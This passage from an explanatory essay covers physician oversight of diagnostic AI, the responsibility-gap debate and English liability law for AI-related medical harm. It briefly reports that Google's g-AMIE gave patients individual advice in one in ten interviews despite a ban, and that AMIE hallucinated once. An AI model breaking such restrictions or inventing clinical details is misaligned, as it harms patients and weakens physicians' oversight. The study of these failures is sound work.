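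The reason is less clear. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility equally leads each party to leave the work to the other, but they didn't measure how responsible the physicians felt. Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI more often than the control group did, and they also changed their answers more often. Since initial accuracy was similar in all four groups, the dynamic group must have been better at choosing when to change. A reminder at the moment of disagreement may have prompted them to look again, while the equal group may have changed their answers too readily.

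The result doesn't show that reminders help physicians catch the AI's mistakes. The study included no planted errors, so some of the gain may have come from physicians correcting their own mistakes after reading good advice. The reminders also can't help when the physician and the AI make the same mistake, because they appear only when the two disagree.

The statements had no legal force, no patient could be harmed, and the physicians knew which arrangement they were under. Liu and Wu also warn that reminders may lose their effect if doctors see them constantly. Each group had only 24 physicians, so a larger trial in a working hospital could easily find a smaller benefit. Still, a hospital could try the dynamic arrangement cheaply, and the finding about full responsibility is a useful warning for anyone who expects liability alone to produce careful review.

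### When overriding the software adds errors

A reviewer who learned to distrust all advice would avoid the harm from wrong advice but lose the benefit of correct advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy below the baseline, but correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely. That figure is probably a ratio of odds, since a tenfold rise in probability is possible only from a baseline of 10% or less.

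Physicians sometimes fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% with conventional resources alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 points higher than the physicians using conventional resources, so it could have helped the physicians who had access much more than it did.

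Newer systems have made this problem harder to ignore. Microsoft's MAI-DxO coordinates several AI agents that ask questions, order tests and debate the diagnosis, as a panel of doctors would. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

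Suppose one of these physicians reviews the system's diagnoses, and their mistakes are independent of the system's. In 100 of the difficult cases, only the system would be right in about 53 (0.83 × 0.64 × 100) and only the physician in about 6 (0.17 × 0.36 × 100). The review would raise the number of correct diagnoses from 83 to 89 if the physician could always tell which answer was right, but lower it to 36 if the physician always preferred their own. In the emergency cases, only the system would be right in about 42 and only the physician in about 9.

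The true number of cases the physician could correct is probably smaller, because cases that are hard for the system are often hard for the physician too. But a reviewer can sometimes help without solving a case. A doctor who doesn't know what is wrong with a patient may still see that the proposed disease doesn't fit and ask for another test.

The problem extends beyond Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, because most of the advantage over physicians comes from a general-purpose model that doctors can already use. According to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, GPT-5 with a short prompt was right in 78.9% of the difficult cases, at an estimated cost of $8,400 per case. MAI-DxO added about four percentage points and cut the cost by about $3,000, but it did not significantly improve results in the emergency cases.

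### What the simulated cases leave out

The comparison may exaggerate how often an override would do harm in a hospital. The physicians were general practitioners and internists working alone, while a hospital would send cases this difficult to specialists or a team. The accuracy gap was also larger when physicians had no reference materials. In 2025, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* reported that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as experienced physicians, who had to work without these materials. The 2026 physicians had them, and the ratio was about 2.3.

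The test was also a written exercise. A second language model, called the Gatekeeper, held the case file and released facts when the physician or the AI asked for them. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* explains that this model could make up an answer if the file had none. Nobody examined a patient, so nobody could notice what a doctor would see at the bedside. In Habli and colleagues' sepsis example, a doctor could help the fluid-overloaded patient because the swelling is visible and the record is incomplete.

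The emergency cases came from patients who were admitted to hospital with an identifiable complaint and had a final diagnosis. They leave out the many people who go to an emergency department and turn out to have nothing serious, so the test is a weak measure of false alarms. They also exclude patients admitted directly to intensive care. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the cases corrected 13 of the reference diagnoses used to score the test.

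Above all, the study measured diagnosis, and a correct diagnosis can still lead to poor treatment. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which consenting patients will use the system alongside their normal care.

The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* (2026) describes a simulation of 120 hypothetical video visits in which experienced doctors outperformed Google's system, particularly at identifying critical warning signs and carrying out physical examinations. Reviewers could sensibly concentrate on these tasks and be slower to overrule a diagnosis that depends mainly on written facts.

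### Google's approval step

Google has tested g-AMIE, a restricted version of its medical chatbot AMIE (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*). The AI interviews the patient, and a physician must review the case before the patient receives any individual advice. The physician can do this later, whenever it suits them.

The AI interviews the patient in three phases. It first collects the patient's symptoms and history, then lists possible diagnoses and asks questions to help choose between them. Finally, it summarises the conversation and invites corrections or questions. At no point is it allowed to tell the patient a diagnosis or recommend a test, treatment or lifestyle change. A second AI agent screens each reply for such advice and has up to three attempts to remove it.

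The AI then writes a four-part note covering the patient's account, the measurable findings, the likely diagnoses and the plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. The physician sees both next to the full transcript, can edit them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The physician remains accountable for the decision.

To test the arrangement, Vedadi and colleagues had actors play patients in 60 scenarios. They ran each scenario once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers followed the same ban on individual advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed all the notes without knowing who had written them, and independent physicians rated the results.

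| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews free of individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

The arrangement also saved time. Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% as long as a full text consultation by a physician, although the consultation times came from an earlier study and the saving doesn't count any follow-up consultations. Physicians took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's notes than those of the human interviewers, probably because the AI wrote more.

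The physicians' review was the weak part. Their edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in only about 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. Their edits helped more often when a human had done the interview. Independent raters approved of the final decision in only half of the g-AMIE cases, and their most common complaint was that the reviewer hadn't edited the notes appropriately. Still, some edits probably helped, since reviewers often added advice to seek more urgent care and sometimes removed invented details.

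As in Utah, the reviewer could judge a case only from what the AI had gathered. The scenarios included warning signs that an interviewer should ask about, and g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them, more than either human group. In one in ten interviews, it also gave the patient some individual advice before any physician had seen the case.

Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates clinicians, who don't normally work by text or under a ban on giving advice. Even so, the results support the AI interview more strongly than the physician's corrections. The approval step lets a physician stop bad advice in time only if they recognise it, and it can't make them good at recognising it. How far such limited control should excuse the physician from blame is a separate question.

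Google first tried AMIE on real patients in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026). Patients chatted with the system up to five days before an urgent care visit, and a physician watched every conversation live by screen sharing. The physician had to interrupt if the patient was at risk of harm, became very distressed or asked to stop. Live review lets a physician step in during the conversation, but it requires them to watch the whole time, so it can't save the time that g-AMIE saved.

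None of the 98 analysed conversations needed a safety stop, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, although the researchers found one hallucination and supervisors clarified clinical points in five cases. The true rate of safety stops could still be as high as 3%. The clinic had also screened out emergencies, and the study excluded people with known pregnancies or psychiatric complaints, according to Libnanews' *AMIE*.

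One clinician considered a conversation somewhat harmful because AMIE had mentioned lymphoma as a possible diagnosis, which might have made the patient anxious. Lymphoma may have been reasonable to consider, and the supervisor's instructions did not clearly require an interruption. Under the g-AMIE arrangement, a physician would have seen the word before the patient did and could have decided whether to include it.

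## When nobody meets the conditions for blame

When a system's mistake injures a patient, a physician who had no realistic chance of recognising the mistake does not seem to deserve blame. Someone else may deserve it, such as the developer who trained the software or the hospital that bought it, but according to the responsibility-gap argument, sometimes nobody does.

### The argument

In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Matthias (2004) began with how people normally assign blame when a machine does harm. If the machine works as its maker specified, they blame the operator, and if it doesn't, they blame the maker. Someone who burns down their own house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. For Matthias, an operating manual transfers control of a device to its user because it describes what the device will do.

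Machines that learn don't fit this pattern. One of Matthias's examples is a neural network that looks for lung cancer in images of biopsied cells. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, so it is more likely to report cancer in healthy people, which can cause them distress and expense. They chose the less dangerous error and could hardly have done better. Requiring an expert to check each diagnosis wouldn't help, because the tool is meant for places that have no senior pathologist. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that they will do some harm for which it can't justly hold anyone responsible.

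Burton and colleagues and Habli and colleagues later applied this idea to clinical software. Their version of the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person deserves moral blame for a harm only if they had relevant control over the action behind it and understood that action and its likely consequences. Recklessness is no excuse for lacking control, and negligence is no excuse for lacking understanding.
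2. When people hand decisions to a complex system in an unpredictable setting, some harm will come from outputs that nobody controlled or understood well enough.
3. In some of these cases, nobody was reckless or negligent.
4. Some harm will therefore occur for which nobody deserves blame.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so a critic has to reject a premise or argue that the conclusion doesn't matter much.

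Matthias argued more narrowly that people lose control because some machines change their own rules during use, so a manufacturer can't know what they will do after the sale. That reason doesn't apply to the AI Clinician, which looks up its recommendations in a table built from old records. Burton and colleagues' argument also covers software that stops learning before anyone uses it, because it relies on the semantic gap and on the difficulty of explaining a system's decisions. They think the responsibility gap is smaller for advisory systems but still exists.

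Habli and colleagues write that nobody in their sepsis example "robustly" meets the conditions, which is weaker than saying that nobody meets them at all. A doctor with limited control might deserve limited blame. On that reading, the gap is the difference between the blame such a harm would normally bring and the blame the people involved deserve.

### Who has an excuse

For Burton and colleagues, a person meets the control condition only if they could affect the result and their action reflected what they intended. The exceptions for recklessness and negligence matter as much as the conditions themselves. A surgeon who operates drunk can't use shaky hands as an excuse, and a doctor who never reads drug warnings can't plead ignorance of them.

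*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a case that shows how the conditions work. A radiologist suspects that a patient's tumour is malignant. An opaque AI tool, which has a better record than the radiologist, reports with high confidence that the tumour is benign. The radiologist defers to the tool and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour turns out to be malignant, and the patient dies because treatment started too late.

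The radiologist made the final decision and knew the tool could be wrong. But the radiologist couldn't change how the tool reached its answer or tell that this was one of its rare mistakes. Automation bias or a heavy workload may also have affected the decision.

This is only a partial excuse, because the radiologist could have recommended a biopsy anyway. Suppose the tool is right in 90% of such disagreements, so the patient has a 10% chance of cancer. If missing a cancer is more than nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy, the radiologist should recommend the biopsy even though the tool is probably right. If the tool is right 99% of the time, missing a cancer has to be more than 99 times as bad to justify recommending the biopsy. The radiologist's excuse therefore gets stronger as the tool gets better.

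The developer chose the training data, the goal and the tests, and so had considerable control over how the tool behaves in general. But nobody on the team intended this patient's result. The team probably knew roughly how often the tool would miss a cancer, but not in which patients. This doesn't excuse the team if it skipped a test that would have shown that the tool did badly on this kind of tumour, or if it knew and kept quiet.

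The safety engineer had to judge whether the tool was safe enough to use. *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2018) explains why this is easier for ordinary machines. Engineers define what the machine does, look for ways it could cause harm, add protective functions and test them. They build more only if the first machine passes, and the copies should then behave the same way. When machines keep learning, each copy can start to behave differently, and engineers may struggle to tell a design error from a learning error.

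Even if the radiologist's tool doesn't learn during use, the safety engineer has a partial excuse. Habli and colleagues point out that the risk to patients is hard to estimate, which limits the engineer's knowledge, and hard to reduce, which limits the engineer's control. But the engineer could have refused to approve the tool. An engineer who approved it without enough evidence was negligent and can't plead ignorance.

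The hospital decided to buy the tool, and it controlled training, staffing and the time radiologists had for each scan. It had no control over individual results and may have known little about how the tool worked, since companies often keep such details secret. A hospital has a good excuse if it chose a well-tested tool and gave its staff time to question the results, but not if it told radiologists always to follow the tool.

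If all four took proper care, the patient's death may be a true responsibility gap. But if even one was careless, that person deserves at least some blame. True gaps may therefore be less common than the argument suggests. Several of the failures described earlier, such as the app that drained insulin pumps, were ordinary faults that better testing might have caught.

### Blame that is shared or hard to trace

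There is a true responsibility gap only if an investigator who knew everything that everyone did and thought before a patient was injured would still find nobody at fault. If one engineer was negligent, the blame was only hard to trace, and if five people each did something wrong, they share the blame.

Shared blame can look like a gap, because each person may correctly say that the harm would have happened anyway. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, discusses two assassins whose bullets pierce a victim's heart at the same moment. Neither could have prevented the death by holding fire, but both are clearly responsible. Similarly, suppose a developer of clinical software leaves a known weakness out of the manual, and the hospital never gives the manual to its radiologists. Correcting only one of these mistakes wouldn't have prevented harm to a patient, but both the developer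 and the hospital deserve blame.

Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that bureaucracies and companies had the problem long before AI. They think AI makes it worse by adding contributors and making the whole process harder to understand.

In *Diffused responsibility*, Bleher and Braun (2022) prefer the term "diffusion", meaning that responsibility could fall on several people and nobody has settled which. Their example is a "digital tumour board", software that scores treatment options for breast cancer. A group of specialists would normally weigh these options, but with the software, developers, suppliers and the people whose data trained it are also involved. Hospitals already deal with diffusion. In Germany, the treating physician, the medical director, the hospital or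 all of them may have to answer for a poor outcome, depending on the contracts.

The danger in diffusion of responsibility is the bystander effect, in which everyone leaves it to someone else to act. Bleher and Braun accept that gaps can occur but attribute them to mismanaged diffusion. They think people can prevent gaps by working out who is responsible for what as circumstances change.

This is a good account of cases in which people's duties are unclear, but it is less convincing when everyone knew their duties and carried them out. Bleher and Braun imagine a case in which the tumour board's software runs correctly and doctors interpret its output sensibly, but biased historical data lead to worse treatment for some patients. If somebody should have checked the data, that person is at fault. If nobody could have detected the bias, a prior agreement could settle who must investigate or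 apologise, but it couldn't make a careful person blameworthy.

Some apparent responsibility gaps may exist because powerful people and companies escape blame they deserve. For example, a company that withholds its records can make its own negligence look like nobody's fault. The Irish Times (2023) reports Matthias's later view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

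### Losses other than blame

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that "responsibility gap" covers at least four different problems. The health examples in the table follow their definitions.

| What is lost | Name of the gap | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Culpability | A patient dies after an error that nobody could reasonably have predicted or prevented |
| Explanation | Moral accountability | A doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
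| Public accountability | Public accountability | A public health service can't explain how a private company's software ranks patients |
| Duty of care | Active responsibility | A manager thinks only about a product's benefits and doesn't see preventing harm as part of the job |

Unlike lost blame, the other losses can occur even if nobody is injured. For example, a doctor may be unable to explain a correct diagnosis, and the patient may need the reasons to decide whether to accept treatment. Making software easier to explain would help with this, but it wouldn't necessarily restore blame, because people might understand exactly how a system reached a wrong answer and still find that nobody could have foreseen it.

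Public accountability weakens when decisions move from officials who meet citizens to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite contractors who could not or would not explain errors in software that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. Utah has reduced this problem by publishing its agreement with Doctronic and some results, although journalists had to obtain later figures from the state.

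People can lose their sense of duty in two ways. They may not realise that preventing harm is part of their job, or they may know it but lack the training, motivation or freedom to act on it. A company whose engineers ignore safety is more likely to injure someone and has a weaker excuse if it does, so this kind of gap can cause harm for which somebody does deserve blame.

Lang and colleagues identify another loss that is especially important in medicine, where doctors are expected to prevent a mistake from happening again. Nobody can find out why an opaque tool misread a particular scan, or simply tell it not to repeat the error. This may overstate the difficulty, because developers can retrain a tool on its mistakes and test it on similar scans without knowing the original cause. Lang and colleagues recommend using errors this way.

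Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that if people can regularly escape blame, they will have less reason to prevent harm, and victims will be less likely to receive compensation. Liu and Wu's experiment gives some reason to doubt that the prospect of blame makes clinicians more careful, but it didn't test companies, which may respond differently.

### Choosing to use an opaque tool

The most direct objection is that a person who chooses to use an opaque tool can't use its opacity as an excuse. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, attributes versions of this view to Daniel Tigard and to Köhler and colleagues, who treat opacity as one more fact to consider when deciding whether to use AI. On this view, the radiologist accepted the risk of an unexplained error by following the tool despite knowing that nobody could explain its answers.

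Tigard also compares AI to pets. As Bleher and Braun report, people hold owners responsible for damage their animals do, even if the owners couldn't foresee or directly control it. Lang and colleagues illustrate Ezio Di Nucci's related point about delegation with an AI tool that runs a weighted lottery for scarce hospital resources. The clinicians who use it are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a weighted board.

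Lang and colleagues reply that the lottery is a poor comparison. The clinicians who used it had already decided how to allocate the resources and only needed something to carry out the draw, but the radiologist used the tool to work out what to do. Refusing to use the tool would also have meant accepting a kind of ignorance, because the radiologist's own judgment is subject to ordinary human error and bias. In their view, people who adopt an opaque tool are responsible for the decision to adopt it, but not for what it then produces.

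This reply is convincing if somebody has tested the tool and found it more accurate than the alternative. The radiologist then had good reason to use it, and bad luck afterwards doesn't make that choice blameworthy. The reply doesn't excuse a hospital that adopted a tool before anyone had measured its accuracy, or that chose an opaque tool when an equally accurate and more understandable one was available. The comparison with pets mainly shows that owners should pay for the damage, and they can owe that payment without deserving blame.

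Giubilini suggests that those who deny the gap have a different kind of responsibility in mind. They mean that doctors are answerable for the harm and owe the patient an explanation, and perhaps an apology, whether or not the doctors deserve blame. A doctor might give a good answer, for example that the tool was better at diagnosis than any doctor available.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, develops this idea into a theory in which a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. Kiener's example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous to dismiss the death as bad luck. The driver should acknowledge what happened and explain to the family what precautions were taken. By contrast, someone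 who opens a door and breaks a vase hidden behind it owes no such explanation, because people have no general duty to look out for hidden vases.

By this standard, the radiologist, the developer, the safety engineer and the hospital may all be answerable for the patient's death. Kiener therefore sees an abundance of responsibility where others see a gap, and thinks the difficulty is how to deal with so many answerable parties. Kiener acknowledges that most philosophers don't count being answerable in this sense as genuine moral responsibility.

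Even if Kiener is right, the argument about blame still holds. Four people can owe the family an explanation when none of them deserves blame, and on Kiener's account an answerable person can avoid blame by showing that they took proper care. But the theory is valuable because it entitles the family to an explanation, which is better than being told that the death was nobody's fault.

### Opacity and tolerable risk in ordinary medicine

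The philosopher Alex London objects that much of medicine is already opaque. Experienced doctors often form an overall impression of a patient without being able to say exactly how, and prescribe some drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. People still hold doctors responsible for these decisions. According to Bleher and Braun, London thinks testing whether a tool is accurate and reliable should take priority over explaining its results.

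Lang and colleagues reply that this objection assumes medicine's existing opacity is harmless and its existing standards are good enough. Even if a regulator accepts a tool that is wrong in 2.5% of cases, that error rate may still be too high. Giubilini infers from this reply that anyone who thinks a doctor wrongs a patient by relying on the most accurate tool available has to say what else the doctor owed the patient, such as more time or a guaranteed minimum level of accuracy.

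London's comparison is a strong argument against the view that opacity by itself removes responsibility. A radiologist who knows how often a tool is wrong, and in which kinds of patients, may understand enough to make a responsible choice. But the comparison doesn't show that gaps never occur. If a doctor correctly prescribes a well-tested drug and the patient dies of an unforeseeable reaction, most people would say that nobody is to blame. This is also a responsibility gap, and medicine has long accepted such gaps.

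Some philosophers think society should accept gaps from AI as well. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a version of this view from Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would tolerate the resulting gap provided that the technology reduces the total risk and keeps the risk to each person as low as technically feasible.

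Simpson and Müller's second condition matters because a tool can reduce the average risk while increasing the risk for a minority. Suppose doctors miss cancer in 100 of every 10,000 patients, and a new tool reduces this to 60. But in a minority group of 500 patients, missed cancers rise from 5 to 10. The tool prevents 40 missed cancers overall but doubles the risk for patients in the minority group. If the developer could feasibly correct this, the second condition rules out the tool in its present form.

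Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but doubt that Simpson and Müller have found a fair way to identify them. Engineers broadly agree on what reasonable care means for a bridge, but there is less agreement about AI, whose behaviour can be unpredictable and depend on several companies and users. Until people agree on a standard of care, they can't reliably tell a tolerable gap from negligence. That is a good reason to develop such standards, but a patient may still be better off with a safer tool and nobody to blame than with a more dangerous doctor who can be blamed.

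### When no clinician decides the case

Giubilini considers only cases in which a clinician makes the final decision, and says that a fully automated service might well create responsibility gaps at the level of the whole health system. Some of the objections are weaker when the service is fully automated.

The objection that people are responsible for harm from an opaque tool because they chose to use it no longer works against clinicians. In the last phase of Utah's pilot, for example, the physician named on a renewal usually won't have chosen to rely on the software for that patient. The objection still applies to whoever decided to deploy the software, perhaps more strongly, because they had months to study the risks. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports a similar argument that people are responsible because they deploy a system they neither understand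 nor control.

A deployer makes one decision for thousands of patients. It can foresee roughly how many errors will occur, but not which patients they will affect. It deserves blame if it accepted a bad error rate or ignored signs that the rate was rising. If the rate was acceptable and the deployer kept checking it, the decision to deploy gives little reason to blame anyone for a particular injury.

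London's comparison with a doctor's unexplained judgement is also weaker when no clinician considers the case. A patient can ask a doctor to think again, and a doctor may notice that someone looks too ill for the usual treatment. The comparison with poorly understood drugs is weaker too, because a person normally decides who should take them. London is still right to emphasise testing, which matters more when nobody will catch errors in individual cases.

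Greater authority weakens the other objections less. Kiener's theory applies to anyone who helped to cause the harm and had a duty to guard against it, so the developer, the safety engineer and the hospital remain answerable. Bleher and Braun's advice to settle responsibilities becomes more useful when there is no treating doctor to turn to. The case for tolerating a gap doesn't depend on a clinician, and it is strongest where the alternative is no care, as in the places Matthias's lung cancer tool was meant to serve.

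Greater authority probably widens the gap in blame for individual injuries, because it removes the person who came closest to meeting both conditions. Wider scope affects the epistemic condition more, since errors are harder to foresee when a system covers more kinds of patients and settings.

### Patients who use health apps

When an app advises patients directly, people may start to blame the patients. Bleher and Braun ask whether a patient who is harmed by following a system's advice is at fault. The review *The impact of digital health technologies on moral responsibility* found that mobile health technologies can make patients more accountable for their own health, and that the literature rarely discusses whether this is appropriate.

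Patients and families are already taking on more of the work of care. *Digital Health Communication Engagement Experiences of Older Adults in Community Contexts* reports that some people with chronic diseases use digital tools to adjust their own medicines, and that their children help them operate devices. Several articles covered by *The Ethics of Digital Well-Being* argue that home health technology overburdens family carers and may make national health services less accountable.

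Patients who have more to do don't automatically deserve more blame. A patient usually controls whether to follow an app's advice, but may know little about medicine and even less about the software. In Matthias's account, an operating manual makes users responsible by describing what a device will do. Nobody can write a complete manual for an app whose advice its own developers can't predict.

A clear warning can still give patients some responsibility. Tandem, for example, sent customers a message about the app that drained its insulin pumps' batteries. A wearer who read the message and ignored it might deserve some blame for running out of power, unlike one who never received it. Either way, the warning would not excuse the company for the original fault.

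The same reasoning applies to patients who answer a chatbot's questions before it renews a prescription. Someone who hides their kidney disease to get a drug deserves some of the blame if the drug harms them, but someone who didn't realise the disease was relevant has a good excuse, especially if the chatbot never asked. It would also be unfair to blame people for failing at a task nobody could manage, such as giving an insulin pump every detail of what they eat.

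### Blaming the system itself

Most authors reject the idea that the system itself could deserve blame, which would close the gap. According to Bleher and Braun, the prevailing view is that AI systems aren't full moral agents because they lack qualities such as emotion, freedom and self-awareness. Giubilini adds that these tools lack intentions that express a system of values, and can't feel ashamed or suffer punishment. A hospital that switches off a faulty program to protect patients isn't punishing the program.

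According to *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, the philosopher Christian List argues that AI systems might bear responsibility in the way that organisations do. People do often blame companies and hospitals, but these organisations act through people who can explain decisions, apologise and change policies. It is much more doubtful that a program could mean an apology, even though it can produce the words.

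Other proposals give software a more limited kind of responsibility. Electronic personhood, for example, would let the law hold a machine liable for the harm it causes. This could help settle who pays, but it wouldn't make the machine deserve blame.

Beckers defines a weaker form of responsibility that can apply to software. A system is responsible for an outcome if its action caused that outcome and, by its own estimates, it could have avoided responsibility by doing something else. Beckers counts the control condition as met whenever the program runs correctly. Developers could build this definition into a system so that it avoids actions that would leave it responsible for harm. Beckers separates this kind of responsibility from blame, which also depends on how bad the outcome was and what would have to be given up to avoid it.

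These proposals may not satisfy an injured patient who wants to know who was at fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note John Danaher's concern that, when nobody deserves blame, people may look for a scapegoat. The clinician who approved the recommendation is likely to be the easiest person to blame.

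## How the law assigns liability for harm involving clinical AI

A court can award compensation without deciding who deserves moral blame, but the injured patient still has to sue someone and prove that the facts fit one of a few kinds of legal claim. When software contributed to the injury, the doctor who used it is often easier to sue than the company that made it.

Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) uses a hypothetical case to show the difficulty of assigning liability. A 64-year-old man with a three-month cough has a chest X-ray. AI software screens the image and highlights nothing. Reassured by this, a consultant radiologist reports no significant abnormality, and the man's GP treats him for possible reflux. Six months later, new scans show lung cancer that has spread to his bones, and he dies a few months after that. A review of the first X-ray finds an abnormality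 that should have led to more tests.

### What the family has to prove

To win a negligence claim, the family must prove a duty of care, a breach of it and resulting harm, each on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not).

The claim can fail on causation even if the radiologist was plainly careless. Suppose earlier chemotherapy would have prolonged life in 40% of patients like this man. The family can't show that he would probably have lived longer, so that part of the claim fails, though it would succeed if the figure were 60%. Even at 40%, they might win damages for pain that earlier treatment would probably have prevented.

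An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's negligence that is closely connected with the job. The hospital can therefore be liable even if it did nothing wrong itself, but the family must first prove that the radiologist was negligent. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* that the doctor therefore carries a finding of fault even when the employer pays. The family could also sue the hospital for its own failings, such as poor training. Nobody can be vicariously liable for the software, because it isn't a legal person and can't commit a legal wrong.

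Product liability is strict, so the family doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. They must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the harm. One missed tumour may not be enough to prove a defect, because a tool that finds 90 of every 100 tumours, as its maker stated, will miss ten while working as described. The family would need evidence that the tool missed more tumours than it should have, or that something specific went wrong with this image.

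### How a liability gap arises

The family would face a liability gap if all these claims failed. If the abnormality had been so faint that most careful radiologists would have missed it, the claim against the radiologist would fail, and so would the vicarious claim against the hospital. The family could sue the developer for negligence, but Mandagere (2026) notes in *You could be liable for not using AI* that that claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the error hard to predict. If product liability law doesn't cover the software either, the family may receive no compensation.

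Carelessness is harder to prove when nobody can see how software reached its answer. An engineer can often find the broken part in a faulty X-ray machine, but with software that has learned from data, an expert may see that the answer was wrong without being able to say why, or whether better testing would have prevented it. If the software misread an X-ray, experiments can help, as long as someone has kept the image and the version of the software that read it. The expert could run the image through that version again, change the image slightly and compare the results.

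Having several suppliers creates a different problem. Suppose three suppliers were careless, and a tumour was missed on an X-ray. One company's image system may have blurred the X-ray, the AI developer may have set the software's alarm threshold too high, or a contractor may have installed an outdated version. An investigator is certain that exactly one of these lapses hid the tumour, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% respectively. The family has proved that somebody's carelessness caused the harm, but all three claims fail under the ordinary test because no single supplier is more likely than not to have caused it.

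English courts have sometimes relaxed that test. In *Fairchild*, a case about workers exposed to asbestos, the claimants only had to show that a defendant's breach had materially increased the risk of the injury. Mandagere reports a suggestion that the opacity of AI might lead courts to take a similar approach, which could help the family in the example.

Another rule covers breaches that combine to cause a single injury. Suppose that any two of the three lapses would have hidden the tumour, but one alone would not. No single lapse was necessary, because the other two would have hidden the tumour anyway. The family may then have to show only that a supplier's lapse "materially contributed to the damage".

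If a developer should have recorded what went into its software and didn't, a judge may also view the family's evidence generously and the developer's critically. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that courts may draw conclusions against a party that failed to preserve or disclose information it controlled. Otherwise, keeping poor records would give companies an advantage in court.

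### The tumour case in England

Under English law, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did. This test comes from *Bolam*, a 1957 case in which a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or restraint. The patient lost because acceptable practice varied at the time. In *Bolitho*, 40 years later, the House of Lords made clear that the accepted practice must also have a logical basis. Berz explains that this allows a court to reject a medical custom that research or technology has made outdated.

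The radiologist in the tumour case would need experts to testify that a responsible colleague could have read the X-ray as normal. That may be difficult, since the later review found an abnormality that called for more tests. The software's answer would help the radiologist's defence only if responsible radiologists would have given it as much weight as this one did.

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement concluding that judges can apply ordinary negligence law to most harm from AI. The statement, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, isn't binding, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that courts will find it persuasive.

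According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a professional who doesn't understand a tool well enough, or doesn't properly supervise its output, is more likely to be found negligent. Not understanding a tool can partly excuse a doctor from moral blame, but a court may see it as a reason not to have used the tool. Even if nobody can explain the tool's answers, a court could expect a radiologist to know its error rate and which patients it suits.

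A radiologist could also be negligent for not using an effective tool. Berz argues that a better average record isn't enough to create a duty to use the tool, partly because an average can hide harm to minority groups. In Berz's view, the duty arises only when an institution has endorsed the tool and doctors have enough information to judge its advice in context.

The Taskforce's view that an NHS trust has a non-delegable duty to its patients may matter most to the family. A trust with this duty can't avoid responsibility by giving part of a patient's care to someone else, so it is unlikely to escape liability for a defective diagnostic tool by blaming the developer. Mishcon de Reya adds that the trust can be liable even if it wasn't negligent in allowing the AI to be used. Its liability is less clear if the developer was careful too, because a non-delegable duty has traditionally been a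 duty to ensure that somebody takes reasonable care.

The table shows how the tumour case might end in an NHS hospital that uses standalone software.

| Who was careless | Likely result for the family |
|---|---|
| Radiologist only | Wins against the radiologist, and the trust pays as employer |
| Developer only | Can sue the developer, but may find it easier to rely on the trust's own duty |
| Both | Can sue either, and will probably choose the radiologist and the trust |
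| Nobody | May get nothing, unless the trust's duty extends this far |

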